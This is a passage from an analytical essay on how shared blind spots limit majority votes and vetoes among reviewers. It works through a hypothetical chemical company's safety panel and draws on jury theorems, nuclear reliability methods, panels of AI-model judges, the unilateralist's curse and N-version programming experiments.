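The two panels have the same individual miss rates and pairwise correlations, so no calculation based on those figures alone could have distinguished them. Braha and de Aguiar credit Kaniovski (2010) with making this point in general and with a way to compute the best and worst majority performance possible for a given competence and correlation. For five interchangeable reviewers with the company's figures, the majority check could miss as little as 3.1% or as much as 19.8%. In the best case, all five fail together on 3.1% of proposals and exactly two fail on a further 28.5%, where the majority outvotes them. In the worst case, exactly three fail on 19.8%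 of proposals, which is just enough to decide the vote, and the panel is less reliable than any one of its members. This exact pattern is unlikely in practice, but because it is possible, a majority of decent reviewers is not guaranteed to do better than one of them.

### What the theorems for dependent voters assume

Several theorems do give such guarantees, by adding a premise about how the votes depend on each other. They differ in which of Condorcet's two premises they change, and in whether the panel's chance of error still approaches zero as the panel grows.

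Ladha's 1992 paper *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* relaxes independence and keeps a competence premise, stated for the voters' average. It gives conditions on average competence and overall dependence under which the majority is still more reliable than the average voter. The reason such conditions exist is that correlation widens the spread of the share of correct votes around its mean. If the mean is well above one half and the spread is small enough, the share seldom falls below one half. For a very large panel whose members are right with probability *p*, a standard inequality for means and variances guarantees that the majority does at least as well as one member whenever the average correlation is no more than

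((*p* − 1/2) / *p*)²

With *p* at 0.855, the limit is 0.17. Both versions of the company's panel exceed it and are still more accurate than their members, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Ladha also showed that negative correlation between groups of voters can make a majority more accurate even when some voters are poorly informed, because the groups then tend to err on different cases.

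Whether the floor disappears as the group grows depends on how the average correlation changes. Braha and de Aguiar cite Pivato (2017), who shows that a majority can still find the truth if the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero. That could happen in a large electorate where people influence only their neighbours. It is a poor description of a review panel whose members all read the same file, since each new reviewer is as strongly correlated with the others as the first five were.

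Dietrich and List change the independence premise to suit this situation. They treat votes as independent once the shared body of evidence is fixed, whereas Condorcet treats them as independent once the truth is fixed. They also change the competence premise, assuming that each juror is more likely than not to match the ideal reading of the evidence, which is the verdict a perfect reasoner would reach from it without knowing the truth. As the jury grows, its majority becomes certain to match the ideal reading, so the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence does not mislead. That probability may be different for guilty and innocent defendants.

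Suppose that the company's inspection reports make 5% of bad proposals look safe, and that each reviewer reads any report correctly 90% of the time. A single reviewer then misses 14.0% of bad proposals, a majority of five misses 5.8%, and a very large panel misses 5.0%. On the misleading reports, a single reviewer does slightly better than a large panel, because the reviewer misreads one in ten of them and so reaches the right answer by accident. In a large panel, the majority outvotes the few who misread such a report. To get below 5%, the company would have to improve the reports or obtain a second source of evidence.

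A similar cap applies to how much anyone can infer from the verdict. Suppose a defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent before the trial, and the evidence points to the truth in 95% of cases, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. In Dietrich and List's model, even a unanimous vote to convict by ten million jurors cannot raise the probability of guilt above 95%. If conviction requires a higher probability, no jury can justify it, however large. In Condorcet's model, a large enough unanimous jury would satisfy any standard short of certainty.

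Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, hold fixed every common cause of the votes, not only the evidence. They call the truth and these causes together "the problem", and the votes are independent once the problem is fixed. In the notation used here, each problem has its own *t*.

This premise is much easier to defend than Condorcet's, but it does not combine well with his assumption that each voter is right more than half the time overall. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of economists who face easy and difficult problems equally often, and who are right on 99% of the easy ones and 49% of the difficult ones. One economist is right 74% of the time. A majority vote among five does about as well, since it is only slightly worse than a coin toss on difficult problems. Among 10,001 economists, however, the majority gets almost every difficult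 problem wrong, and its overall accuracy falls to about 51%.

They therefore replace the competence premise as well. On their version, voters are at least as likely to face a problem they get right with probability 0.7 as one they get right with probability 0.3, and likewise for every other pair of probabilities equally far above and below one half. Under both premises, the probability of a correct majority rises or stays the same as the group grows. It tends to the share of easy problems plus half the share of borderline ones, which is the one-half result again. If 80% of the economists' problems are easy and 20% are difficult, a majority of economists will be right at most 80% of the time, however many of them vote.

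The graded panel satisfies the new competence premise, since low values of *t* are always more common than the corresponding high values. The blind-spot panel does not satisfy it, because its reviewers are certain to fail on 5% of proposals and certain to succeed on none. Its miss rate still falls steadily as the panel grows, so this premise too is sufficient but not necessary. In practice, whether the premise holds depends on the mix of problems a panel actually receives. If the people who submit proposals learn what the reviewers tend to overlook, difficult cases may become more common, and a larger panel could then do worse than a smaller one.

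Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004), in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, give an example in which voters are competent on average but a majority vote gains almost nothing. One number between 0.1 and 1 is drawn uniformly at random, and every voter then votes correctly with that probability. Each voter is right 55% of the time overall, and the majority is right at most 55.6% of the time, however many voters there are. No other way of counting the votes would do better in this example. Häggström and colleagues attribute the problem to "the quality of the information to start with".

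They also state when a majority becomes reliable. A voter's effect is the probability that the group is right when this voter is right, minus the probability that the group is right when this voter is wrong. If every voter's probability of being right exceeds one half by at least some fixed margin, and every voter's effect is close to zero, the majority is almost certainly right. In a very large panel with the 5% blind spot, the verdict is always right when a given reviewer is right, but only 66% of the time when that reviewer is wrong. The effect is therefore 0.34, and adding reviewers does not reduce it. One reviewer can hardly have influenced so large a vote, so an effect of this size comes from a common cause.

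Other assumptions about how *t* varies produce other floors. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that each AI model's error depends on a hidden score, partly common to all the models and partly its own. Both parts follow a bell curve, and the model errs when its score falls below a threshold. For equally accurate models the floor is

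Φ(Φ⁻¹(*q*) / √*ρ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *ρ* is the correlation between two models' hidden scores. This is again the share of cases on which a model errs more often than not. A hidden correlation of 0.55 corresponds to the company's error correlation of 0.31, and the floor is then 7.7%, almost the same as in the graded version. It applies to the best possible way of combining the votes, provided that the models are equally good at recognising true and false statements and that both occur equally often.

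### When most of the crowd is wrong

These theorems would matter little if cases with *t* above one half were rare. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) found a class of them in sports betting, which people often cite as an example of a wise crowd. Over a full season, fans wagered more than $20,000 on American football games against a point spread. If the spread is seven points, a bet on the favourite pays only if the favourite wins by more than seven.

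The spreads in the experiment made underdogs the better bet, but the crowd still chose favourites more often, even when the bettors knew how the spreads had been set. A likely explanation is that the better team comes to mind at once, and people then answer the easy question of who will win instead of whether that team will beat the spread. The bias grew as bettors gained experience over the season. Simmons and colleagues suggest that the bettors explained their successes and failures in ways that reinforced intuitive choices.

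A larger crowd of such bettors would only have picked favourites more reliably. When the crowd instead estimated the difference in points between the two teams, its predictions were unbiased and more accurate. The flaw therefore depended on how the question was asked, which suggests an easy remedy for some review panels. The company could ask each reviewer how many leaks per year to expect, rather than whether a change is acceptable, and compare the average estimate with a limit. This would not correct a flaw in the data behind the estimates.

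Shank found in *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd* that the percentage of wagers on the favourite rises as more bettors take part. If newcomers were like the existing bettors, that percentage would settle rather than keep rising. So either newcomers lean more heavily towards favourites, or the games that attract many bettors are different. In the first case, enlarging the crowd raises *t*, which the calculations above don't allow for.

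A vote among AI models can correct some of the best model's errors but also override some of its right answers. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) had 17 models answer 20,001 questions about pictures and combined their answers in a vote weighted by each model's accuracy. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model gave the right answer and the majority did not. The best model scored 79% on these questions (the scoring allowed partial credit). The vote scored zero, largely because of how Bugaud selected the questions. On another 7.1%, the best model was wrong and some other model was right, and the vote scored 31%. Relative to the best model, the first group lowered the vote's overall score by about 2.0 percentage points and the second raised it by about 2.2. Over all the questions, the vote scored 86.7% and the best model 86.3%.

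### The best reviewer and the average reviewer

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4%. The vote failed on 48 questions, and on all but five of those at least one model had chosen the right answer. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

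Some causes of the shared errors are easy to identify. A few of the hardest questions concerned a government resolution that the models had not been given, and another depended on a court ruling too recent for their training data. The models also tended to avoid options such as "none of the above" when a more specific one looked plausible. One question was faulty because one option gave a percentage in words and a different percentage in figures. Adding more voters of the same kind would not have helped with any of these problems, though supplying the missing documents might have.

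Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting "does not help". That is right if the alternative is the best model, but someone who needs a panel often does not know which member is best. The 15 models averaged 74.6% accuracy, so using the vote instead of a randomly picked model would have raised accuracy by nearly ten percentage points on average. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models. Kohli's panel of nine judges also did better than its average member on the dataset where both figures are known. Human experts have reputations but seldom a scored record, so the average member may well be the fairer comparison for a human panel.

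Finding the best reviewer takes many cases with known answers. With all 305 questions, Manrique and colleagues could establish that Gemini was better than every other model, but they could not reliably rank the next three, whose accuracies were between 85.6% and 86.9%. If a company had only 30 scored cases, luck would typically shift the measured accuracy of a reviewer who is right about 87% of the time by six points in either direction. The reviewer with the highest score might easily be the third or fourth best.

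A reviewer who is best on one kind of case may be mediocre on another. Bugaud's best model on the first set of questions scored 59.0% on a second set, which tested reasoning about how objects in a picture relate to each other. Ten of the other 16 models did better. The weighted vote scored 64.0% on that set, just below the best single model's 64.3%. Using the winner of the first test instead of the vote would therefore have lowered accuracy by five percentage points. The comparison slightly favors the vote, because its weights used the models' accuracy on the second set, which someone choosing a single model from the first test would not have known.

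## What a veto adds and what it costs

A veto is much safer than the majority check where reviewers tend to disagree, but it doesn't help when all of them fail. A company that adopts a veto prevents some accidents but also loses some improvements.

### What gets past five vetoes

As before, let *t* be the probability that a reviewer misses the danger in a particular proposal. If the reviewers err independently on that proposal, all *n* of them miss it with probability *t*ⁿ. Over all bad proposals, therefore,

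miss rate under a veto = average of *t*ⁿ

The chance that all five reviewers miss a flaw has to be calculated for each proposal and then averaged. Raising the average miss rate of 14.5% to the fifth power gives 0.006%, which is right only if every proposal is equally hard. When *t* varies, hard proposals account for most of the flaws that all five miss. A proposal with a *t* of 0.9 gets past five reviewers 59% of the time, while one with a *t* of 0.1 does so once in 100,000 times.

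The two versions of the chemical company's panel fare very differently, despite having the same individual miss rate and error correlation. With a 5% blind spot and a 10% miss rate elsewhere, five vetoes miss

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0500

In the graded version, *t* follows a Beta distribution with *a* = 0.322 and *b* = 1.90, and the average of *t*⁵ is

[*a*(*a* + 1)…(*a* + 4)] / [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* + 1)…(*a* + *b* + 4)] ≈ 0.0145

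or 1.4% before rounding up. The table gives the miss rates for other panel sizes.

| Number of vetoes | Independent errors | Blind spot | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| 9 | under 0.001% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| Very many | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |

The blind-spot panel misses fewer bad proposals than the graded panel under the majority check (5.8% against 10.2%), but more than three times as many under a veto. A veto can improve on the majority check only when three or four of the five reviewers miss a danger and the rest see it. This happens with 8.7% of bad proposals in the graded panel and 0.8% in the blind-spot panel.

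Adding reviewers does not help with a blind spot they all share, whether they are engineers or the idealised people who would hold a veto in coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for aligning AI. In the graded panel, adding reviewers keeps lowering the miss rate, but slowly. When the number of reviewers, *n*, is large, a bad proposal has a substantial chance of passing only if its *t* is within about 1/*n* of 1. The share of such proposals is roughly proportional to *n*^(−1.9), where 1.9 is the parameter *b*, so doubling a large panel divides its miss rate by about 3.7. If errors were independent, each added reviewer would divide it by 6.9.

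Even this slow improvement depends on the Beta curve's assumption that no bad proposal is impossible to catch, though some may be very hard, and the company can hardly check this. If 1% of bad proposals were impossible for these reviewers to catch, the miss rate would never fall below 1%. The records of five reviewers would look much the same either way, since 14 unanimous misses in 1,000 bad proposals could be 14 very hard ones, or ten impossible ones and four that were merely hard.

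The individual miss rate and the correlation don't determine how much a veto helps. With five interchangeable reviewers and the company's figures, the veto could miss anywhere from none of the bad proposals to 5.95% of them. It misses none if, for example, exactly four reviewers fail on 9.9% of bad proposals, exactly one fails on 32.8%, and none fails on the rest. It misses 5.95% if all five fail whenever any two do. All five can miss a proposal only if every pair misses it, so the joint miss rate of the pair that least often fails together is a practical upper limit on the veto's miss rate.

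Models that use only pairwise correlations can be badly wrong here. *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) describes one in which every pair of jurors has the same correlation and all correlations among three or more jurors are zero. Kaniovski and Zaigraev stress that the zeros are a modelling assumption. With the company's figures, that assumption would put the veto's miss rate at 0.12%, about a twelfth of the graded panel's rate and a fortieth of the blind-spot panel's.

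In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured a mean error correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They found that the best voting method depends on whether errors are shared by most judges or concentrated in a smaller group, and they recommend using trusted examples to choose the method before applying it to new data. For a veto, the relevant figure is the share of trusted examples that every reviewer gets wrong, which was 5.1% for Kohli's nine language models on the first set of sentence pairs.

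### The beta-factor method

Reliability engineers have long faced the same problem with backup equipment. If any one of three pumps can cool a reactor, cooling fails only when all three fail. Multiplying the three failure probabilities understates that risk, because a single flood or maintenance error can disable every pump at once.

The beta-factor method allows for such events with one extra number (which has nothing to do with the Beta distribution). It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables the whole group, and that the other failures strike components independently. If each component fails with probability *q*, all *n* fail together with a probability of about

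β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ

Adding backups reduces only the second term. The blind-spot panel fits this description almost exactly, with a β of 0.05/0.145, or 0.34. A shared blind spot can make all five reviewers fail together, just as a flood can disable five pumps in the same basement.

According to *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the method ignores failures that involve more than one member of a group but not all of them. It therefore describes the graded panel poorly, because two, three or four of the panel's reviewers often miss the same danger. An analyst who knew only how often pairs of those reviewers failed together would estimate β at 0.35 and expect the veto to miss 5.1% of bad proposals, which errs on the side of caution because it is about three and a half times the true figure.

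The NRC's own risk models use the alpha-factor method, which needs records of how many components failed in each event. The factor α₁ is the share of failure events that involved one component, α₂ the share that involved two, and so on. For three components of which one must work, the probability that all fail is

(α₁*q*)³ + 1.5(α₁*q*)(α₂*q*) + α₃*q*

The terms cover three separate failures, one separate failure plus a shared failure of the other two, and a shared failure of all three. Suppose that *q* is 14.5%, and that 80% of failure events involve one component, 10% involve two and 10% involve all three. The total is then 1.9%, nearly four fifths of it from shared failures of all three. The company could estimate these factors from its table of how many reviewers missed each proposal. Where records are scarce, as they will be for most new panels, the NRC still considers the simpler beta-factor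 method useful.

### The price of an objection

Suppose each of the five reviewers wrongly objects to 10% of sound proposals. If these objections are independent, a sound proposal gets past all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the veto blocks 41% of sound proposals. The majority check blocks only 0.9%. If the objections instead have a correlation of 0.30, and the probability of objection varies across proposals according to a Beta distribution with the same 10% mean, the veto blocks 27% and the majority check 6.4%. The veto blocks fewer sound proposals when objections are correlated because the mistaken objections fall on fewer proposals.

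Whether the veto is worth its price depends on how much worse a miss is than a false block. Take equal numbers of sound and bad proposals, and count the harm of one false block as 1. The veto does less harm in total than the majority check if the harm of a miss exceeds

(veto's false blocks − majority's false blocks) / (majority's misses − veto's misses)

For the blind-spot panel with independent objections, the break-even value is

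(0.4095 − 0.0086) / (0.0581 − 0.0500) ≈ 49

and for the graded panel with correlated objections it is

(0.271 − 0.064) / (0.102 − 0.0145) ≈ 2.4

Most of the gap comes from the misses. The blind-spot panel's break-even value falls only to 25 if its objections are correlated, and the graded panel's rises only to 4.6 if its objections are independent. If the company receives nine sound proposals for every bad one, the break-even values are nine times as high, about 440 and 21. An explosion may well be 440 times as harmful as a forgone improvement, but a leak that someone would notice within a day probably isn't.

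There are also rules between a bare majority and a single objection. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how many approvals a committee should require if its members err independently. Raising the requirement from four approvals to five changes the verdict only on proposals that draw exactly one objection, so the stricter rule pays if the misses it prevents among those outweigh its false blocks. For the company's figures, the break-even value is

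(0.9 / 0.145)⁴ × (0.1 / 0.855) ≈ 174

The first bracket compares how often a reviewer approves sound proposals and bad ones, and the second compares how often a reviewer objects to each. Sah and Stiglitz show that a committee should require more approvals as the proposals it receives get worse. A bare majority is best if reviewers are as likely to approve a bad proposal as to reject a sound one and the average proposal would break even. A larger majority is best if reviewers are more likely to approve a bad proposal than to reject a sound one and the average proposal would lose money.

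The same calculation works for panels with a shared flaw if we count how often exactly three or four reviewers miss a danger. Each stricter rule is worth adopting only if a miss does enough harm relative to a false block, and the table shows the minimum ratio for each rule.

| Misses and objections | Two objections are better than the majority check above | One objection is better than two above |
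|---|---|---|
| Both independent | 3.3 | 174 |
| Blind spot, independent objections | 9.5 | 767 |
| Graded, correlated objections | 1.2 | 4.4 |

For the blind-spot panel, requiring two objections to stop a proposal gives nearly all the protection of a veto. It misses 5.04% of bad proposals and blocks 8.1% of sound ones, a fifth as many as the veto does. Moving to a full veto would make sense only if the company considered a miss at least 767 times as harmful as a false block. In the graded panel, a much lower ratio would justify the move, because four reviewers fairly often miss a danger that the fifth sees.

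*Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports a test of such an intermediate rule on 14 AI models that judged whether other models' outputs were valid. The judges often passed invalid outputs. Across six models whose outputs humans had also labelled, the largest error was 17.6% for the worst single judge and 14.8% for a majority vote. Rejecting an output as soon as four of the 14 judges called it invalid reduced the largest error to 2.8%. A panel that objects too readily would need a higher threshold. *Beyond Consensus* also concludes that the judges' biases limit how many invalid outputs any such rule can catch.

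A company can also reach the same decisions as a veto with fewer reviews. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, each reviewer sees only the proposals that the one below has approved. As under a veto, a proposal passes only if every reviewer approves it, but the first objection ends the process. If each of *n* reviewers approves with probability *p*, a proposal needs (1 − *p*ⁿ)/(1 − *p*) reviews on average. With five reviewers and independent errors, a sound proposal needs 4.1 reviews and a bad one 1.2, whereas a committee of five always conducts five. Approving a sound proposal takes longer, though, because the five reviews happen one after another. A later reviewer who knows that others have already approved may also look less carefully, which the formula does not account for.

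### Why unanimity can look worse than one juror

Kaniovski and Zaigraev showed in 2011 that a jury that needs unanimity is always less competent than a single juror, which seems to rule out vetoes. The result depends on how they define competence, which is the probability of a correct verdict. Their model, also used in the 2026 paper, assumes that each juror is equally likely to be right whichever verdict is correct. A jury that needs unanimity then gets a case right only if all its members do. That can't happen more often than a given juror is right, and it happens less often unless the jurors are perfectly correlated.

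Applied to the chemical company, the theorem would count a bad proposal as correctly stopped only if all five reviewers objected. If each reviewer independently catches 85.5% of bad proposals, all five would object to 46% of them. Under a real veto, one objection is enough, so the group would stop 99.99%. Sound proposals do need all five reviewers to be right, because a single objection blocks them. The theorem treats the two kinds of error alike, so it correctly accounts for the sound proposals a veto blocks but leaves out the additional bad ones it stops.

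Even if we measure misses and false blocks separately, five reviewers with vetoes do worse than one reviewer when both errors count equally. With equal numbers of sound and bad proposals, a single reviewer at the company is wrong about 12% of the time, while five with vetoes are wrong 14% of the time in the graded panel with correlated objections and 23% of the time in the blind-spot panel with independent ones. But the graded panel does less harm than a single reviewer once a miss is 1.3 times as harmful as a false block, and the blind-spot panel does once a miss is 3.3 times as harmful.

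### Reviewers who suppress their doubts

These figures are based on the assumption that reviewers judge proposals the same way under every rule. Sah and Stiglitz defend a version of that assumption. They show that a committee member who wants the best outcome will follow the evidence rather than vote against it, however many approvals the committee requires. But they compare only those two ways of voting and don't consider a member who ignores the evidence and approves everything.

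*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that requiring unanimity to convict can lead jurors to vote against their own judgment. The vote of a juror who doubts the defendant's guilt makes a difference only if all the others vote to convict. In that case the others have presumably found the evidence strong, so the juror may reasonably conclude that the doubts are mistaken. If many jurors reason this way, they may convict an innocent defendant even though several of them privately had doubts. The paper found that unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that the probability of convicting an innocent person can even increase with the size of the jury.

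A reviewer with a veto is in the same position. Suppose errors are independent and one of the company's reviewers finds a warning sign. The reviewer's objection changes the outcome only if the other four approve. Four approvals are 1,484 times as likely for a sound proposal as for a bad one, while a warning sign is 8.55 times as likely for a bad one. If sound and bad proposals are equally common, the odds are then 174 to 1 that the proposal is sound. The reviewer should therefore approve unless passing a bad proposal is more than 174 times as harmful as blocking a sound one.

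Reviewers can't all reason this way every time, because approvals given regardless of the evidence would carry no information. In equilibrium, each reviewer ignores only some warnings. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false block, the company's reviewers would approve despite a warning 18% of the time. The veto would then miss 0.25% of bad proposals instead of 0.006%, and still block 35% of sound ones. With twelve reviewers, it would miss 0.47% and block 40%. As the panel grows, these figures approach 0.65% and 45%, so extra reviewers make both errors more common.

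The value of 174 is also the point above which a veto is better than a rule that requires four approvals, because both calculations concern proposals with exactly one objection. Reviewers who share the company's aims will suppress warnings only if the rule is too strict for those aims. For one sound and one bad proposal, with a miss again ten times as harmful as a false block, the expected harm under the veto is 0.41 if everyone votes honestly and 0.37 if they suppress some warnings. If the company required four approvals instead, reviewers would have no reason to suppress warnings, and the expected harm would be 0.10.

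How far a reviewer should defer to the others also depends on what the panel's members have in common. In the graded panel with correlated objections, four approvals are much weaker evidence of safety, since a well-hidden danger would also produce them, and a reviewer should report a warning whenever a miss is more than 4.4 times as harmful as a false block. In the blind-spot panel, the threshold is 767 times, because anyone who sees a warning can infer that the proposal lies outside the blind spot, where the other reviewers are reliable. Few reviewers would know their panel well enough to infer this, and one who did so wrongly would suppress the only objection.

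There is some evidence that people vote this way. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* describes groups of three or six people who faced a decision like a jury's, with either a majority or unanimity needed to convict. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted to convict even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But the participants knew the structure of the problem, and a reviewer who has just found corrosion in a pipe may be less inclined to reason about hypothetical votes.

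*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) replies that real juries can end in a mistrial and that jurors can talk to each other. The first point also applies to review panels. If a lone vote against conviction leads to a new trial rather than an acquittal, a juror with doubts loses less by voting honestly. The company could likewise let an objection send a proposal back for another inspection instead of ending it. False blocks would then do less harm, and reviewers would have less reason to keep a warning to themselves.

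### When any one member can act

The reverse of a veto is a rule under which one approval is enough. Sah and Stiglitz call an organisation with this rule a polyarchy. The rule makes sense where most ideas are harmless and good ones are easy to overlook. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) considered the conditions that favour polyarchies more plausible than those that favour hierarchies. But the rule is dangerous where one mistake harms everybody. If each of the five reviewers ran a separate plant and could adopt a proposal alone, a bad proposal would have a 54% chance of being adopted by at least one plant, assuming independent errors.

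*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines groups in which any member can act for all. In one example, each of twenty countries can cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead. Each country estimates the value of the action with some random error, and the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome, even though no country is selfish or biased.

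In Bostrom and colleagues' model, errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If an action's true value is −1, a single agent mistakes it for beneficial about 16% of the time. Among five independent agents, at least one does so 58% of the time. A veto reverses the problem, because the most pessimistic estimate decides. If an action is worth +1 and all five must agree to it, at least one of them blocks it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues therefore treat the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as a case of the unilateralist's curse, so far as they reflect honest judgements about the common good.

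Shared errors weaken a group of vetoes, but they make the curse milder where anyone can act alone. At least one of the company's five plants would adopt 44% of bad proposals in the blind-spot version and 37% in the graded version, compared with 54% if errors were independent. The rates are lower because the plants tend to make mistakes on the same proposals, which leaves fewer proposals that at least one plant gets wrong.

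Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act or block alone should become less ready to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias. They might pool their information, hold a majority vote, or each demand stronger evidence. If both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, an agent in a group of four should act only when its estimate exceeds 1, rather than 0. Someone with a veto should ask what the proposal would be worth if everyone else favoured it. Feddersen and Pesendorfer warned about this reasoning in jurors. The advice is good when errors are independent and wrongly approving a proposal is as harmful as wrongly blocking it, as in Bostrom and colleagues' model. A safety reviewer whose colleagues share a flaw, and who fears an explosion more than a delay, has much less reason to follow it.

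There is also a historical objection, which Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves. Many advances began with people who defied the majority, and most colleagues of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have voted against the leak. They concede that the principle might not have done more good than harm in the past, and the critical essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful defiance may be easier to remember, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse partly offset this discouragement. Either could be true, but then to establish that a group acts too often, one has to know how strongly its members are already held back as well as how many are able to act.

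## Choosing reviewers who fail in different places

The chemical company's blind-spot panel misses 5% of bad proposals with five vetoes, and it would still miss 5% with fifty. To do better, the company has to recruit someone who fails on other proposals. Under a veto, a newcomer can lower the miss rate only by catching proposals that all the present reviewers miss, so

new miss rate = old miss rate × (1 − *c*)

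where *c* is the share of the panel's remaining misses that the newcomer catches.

Suppose the company is choosing between two candidates for a sixth reviewer with a veto. The first is just like the present reviewers, with a miss rate of 14.5% and the same blind spot. Adding this candidate would leave the panel's miss rate at 5.0%. The second misses 41% of bad proposals overall but catches 40% of those in the blind spot, which would cut the panel's miss rate to 3.0%. If the company ranked the two by overall accuracy, it would hire the first and end up with the higher panel miss rate.

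A comparison of candidates also has to count false blocks, because anyone who objects often enough will catch part of a blind spot by luck. A reviewer who objected to 40% of all proposals at random would catch 40% of the blind spot, as the weaker candidate does, but would also block 40% of the sound proposals that the other five approve. If the five object independently, they let 59% of sound proposals through. If the weaker candidate objects to a tenth of those, adding them to the group increases false blocks by 5.9 percentage points and reduces misses by 2.0 points. With equal numbers of sound and bad proposals, that is worthwhile if a miss is more than three times as harmful as a false block. The threshold is 12 times for the random objector and about 6,900 times for the candidate who resembles the other reviewers, assuming that candidate also objects to a tenth of sound proposals.

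The value of *c* depends on who is already on the panel. Two candidates who each catch 40% of the blind spot may catch the same 40%, and then the second adds nothing. If their catches are independent, hiring both reduces the miss rate to 1.8%. The company should therefore choose one reviewer at a time and test the next candidates on the bad proposals the panel still misses. Of the 1,000 bad proposals in its set, 50 fall in the blind spot, so luck would typically shift a measured *c* of 40% by seven points either way.

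Under a majority check, one such reviewer achieves very little. The other five would outvote the newcomer on every proposal in the blind spot.

### Why separate work is not enough

An obvious way to get different failures is to have people work separately. Software engineers have tried this in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program from one specification without contact, all the versions run on the same inputs, and a vote settles any disagreement. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that cost was a major obstacle. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started experimenting with the method again.

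Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separate teams do not produce independent failures. They imagine a large population of programmers and define the difficulty of an input as the share of that population whose programs fail on it. This is the same quantity as *t*, the probability that a reviewer misses a particular danger. If we pick two programs at random, both fail on a given input with probability *t*². Averaged over all inputs, both fail with probability

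*p*² + variance of *t*

where *p* is the average failure rate. A variance cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

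Small differences in difficulty between inputs can matter a great deal when failures are rare. In one hypothetical example, a single version fails on 0.02% of inputs, and no more than a tenth of the programmers get any given input wrong. A vote among five versions cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas a calculation that assumed independence would give a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

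The formula describes the average pair of programs. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs. A company that tests its candidates can look for a pair of reviewers like this, but one that picks reviewers at random and only has them work separately should expect them to fail together more often than if their failures were independent.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

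The best-known test of independence came a year later. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program they had strong reason to trust.

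The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of the inputs. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. Two or more of the students' programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

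About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined all occurred at both universities, so they were not due to one department's teaching.

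Advocates of N-version programming objected strongly, above all Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and some of his former students. They blamed the result on a casual programming process and inadequate testing, and said that a more disciplined method gave different results. In their own experiment with six programs, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that programs can fail together without containing identical faults, so counting identical faults does not test independence. Knight and Leveson's programs had also failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also cited a NASA-led study, in which one of the critics had taken part, that reached the same conclusion as theirs using 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's.

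On independence, Knight and Leveson have the better case. Their critics may be right that stricter methods would reduce the number of shared faults, but at the time nobody had compared two methods on the same problem. Knight and Leveson also claimed less than their critics supposed. They studied one small program and concluded only that its versions did not fail independently. Voting still helped. According to the figures in their reply, the average failure rate of a three-program vote was 0.004%, about a seventeenth of a single program's rate. If the programs had failed independently, it would have been roughly 0.0001%.

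### Reviewers who use different methods

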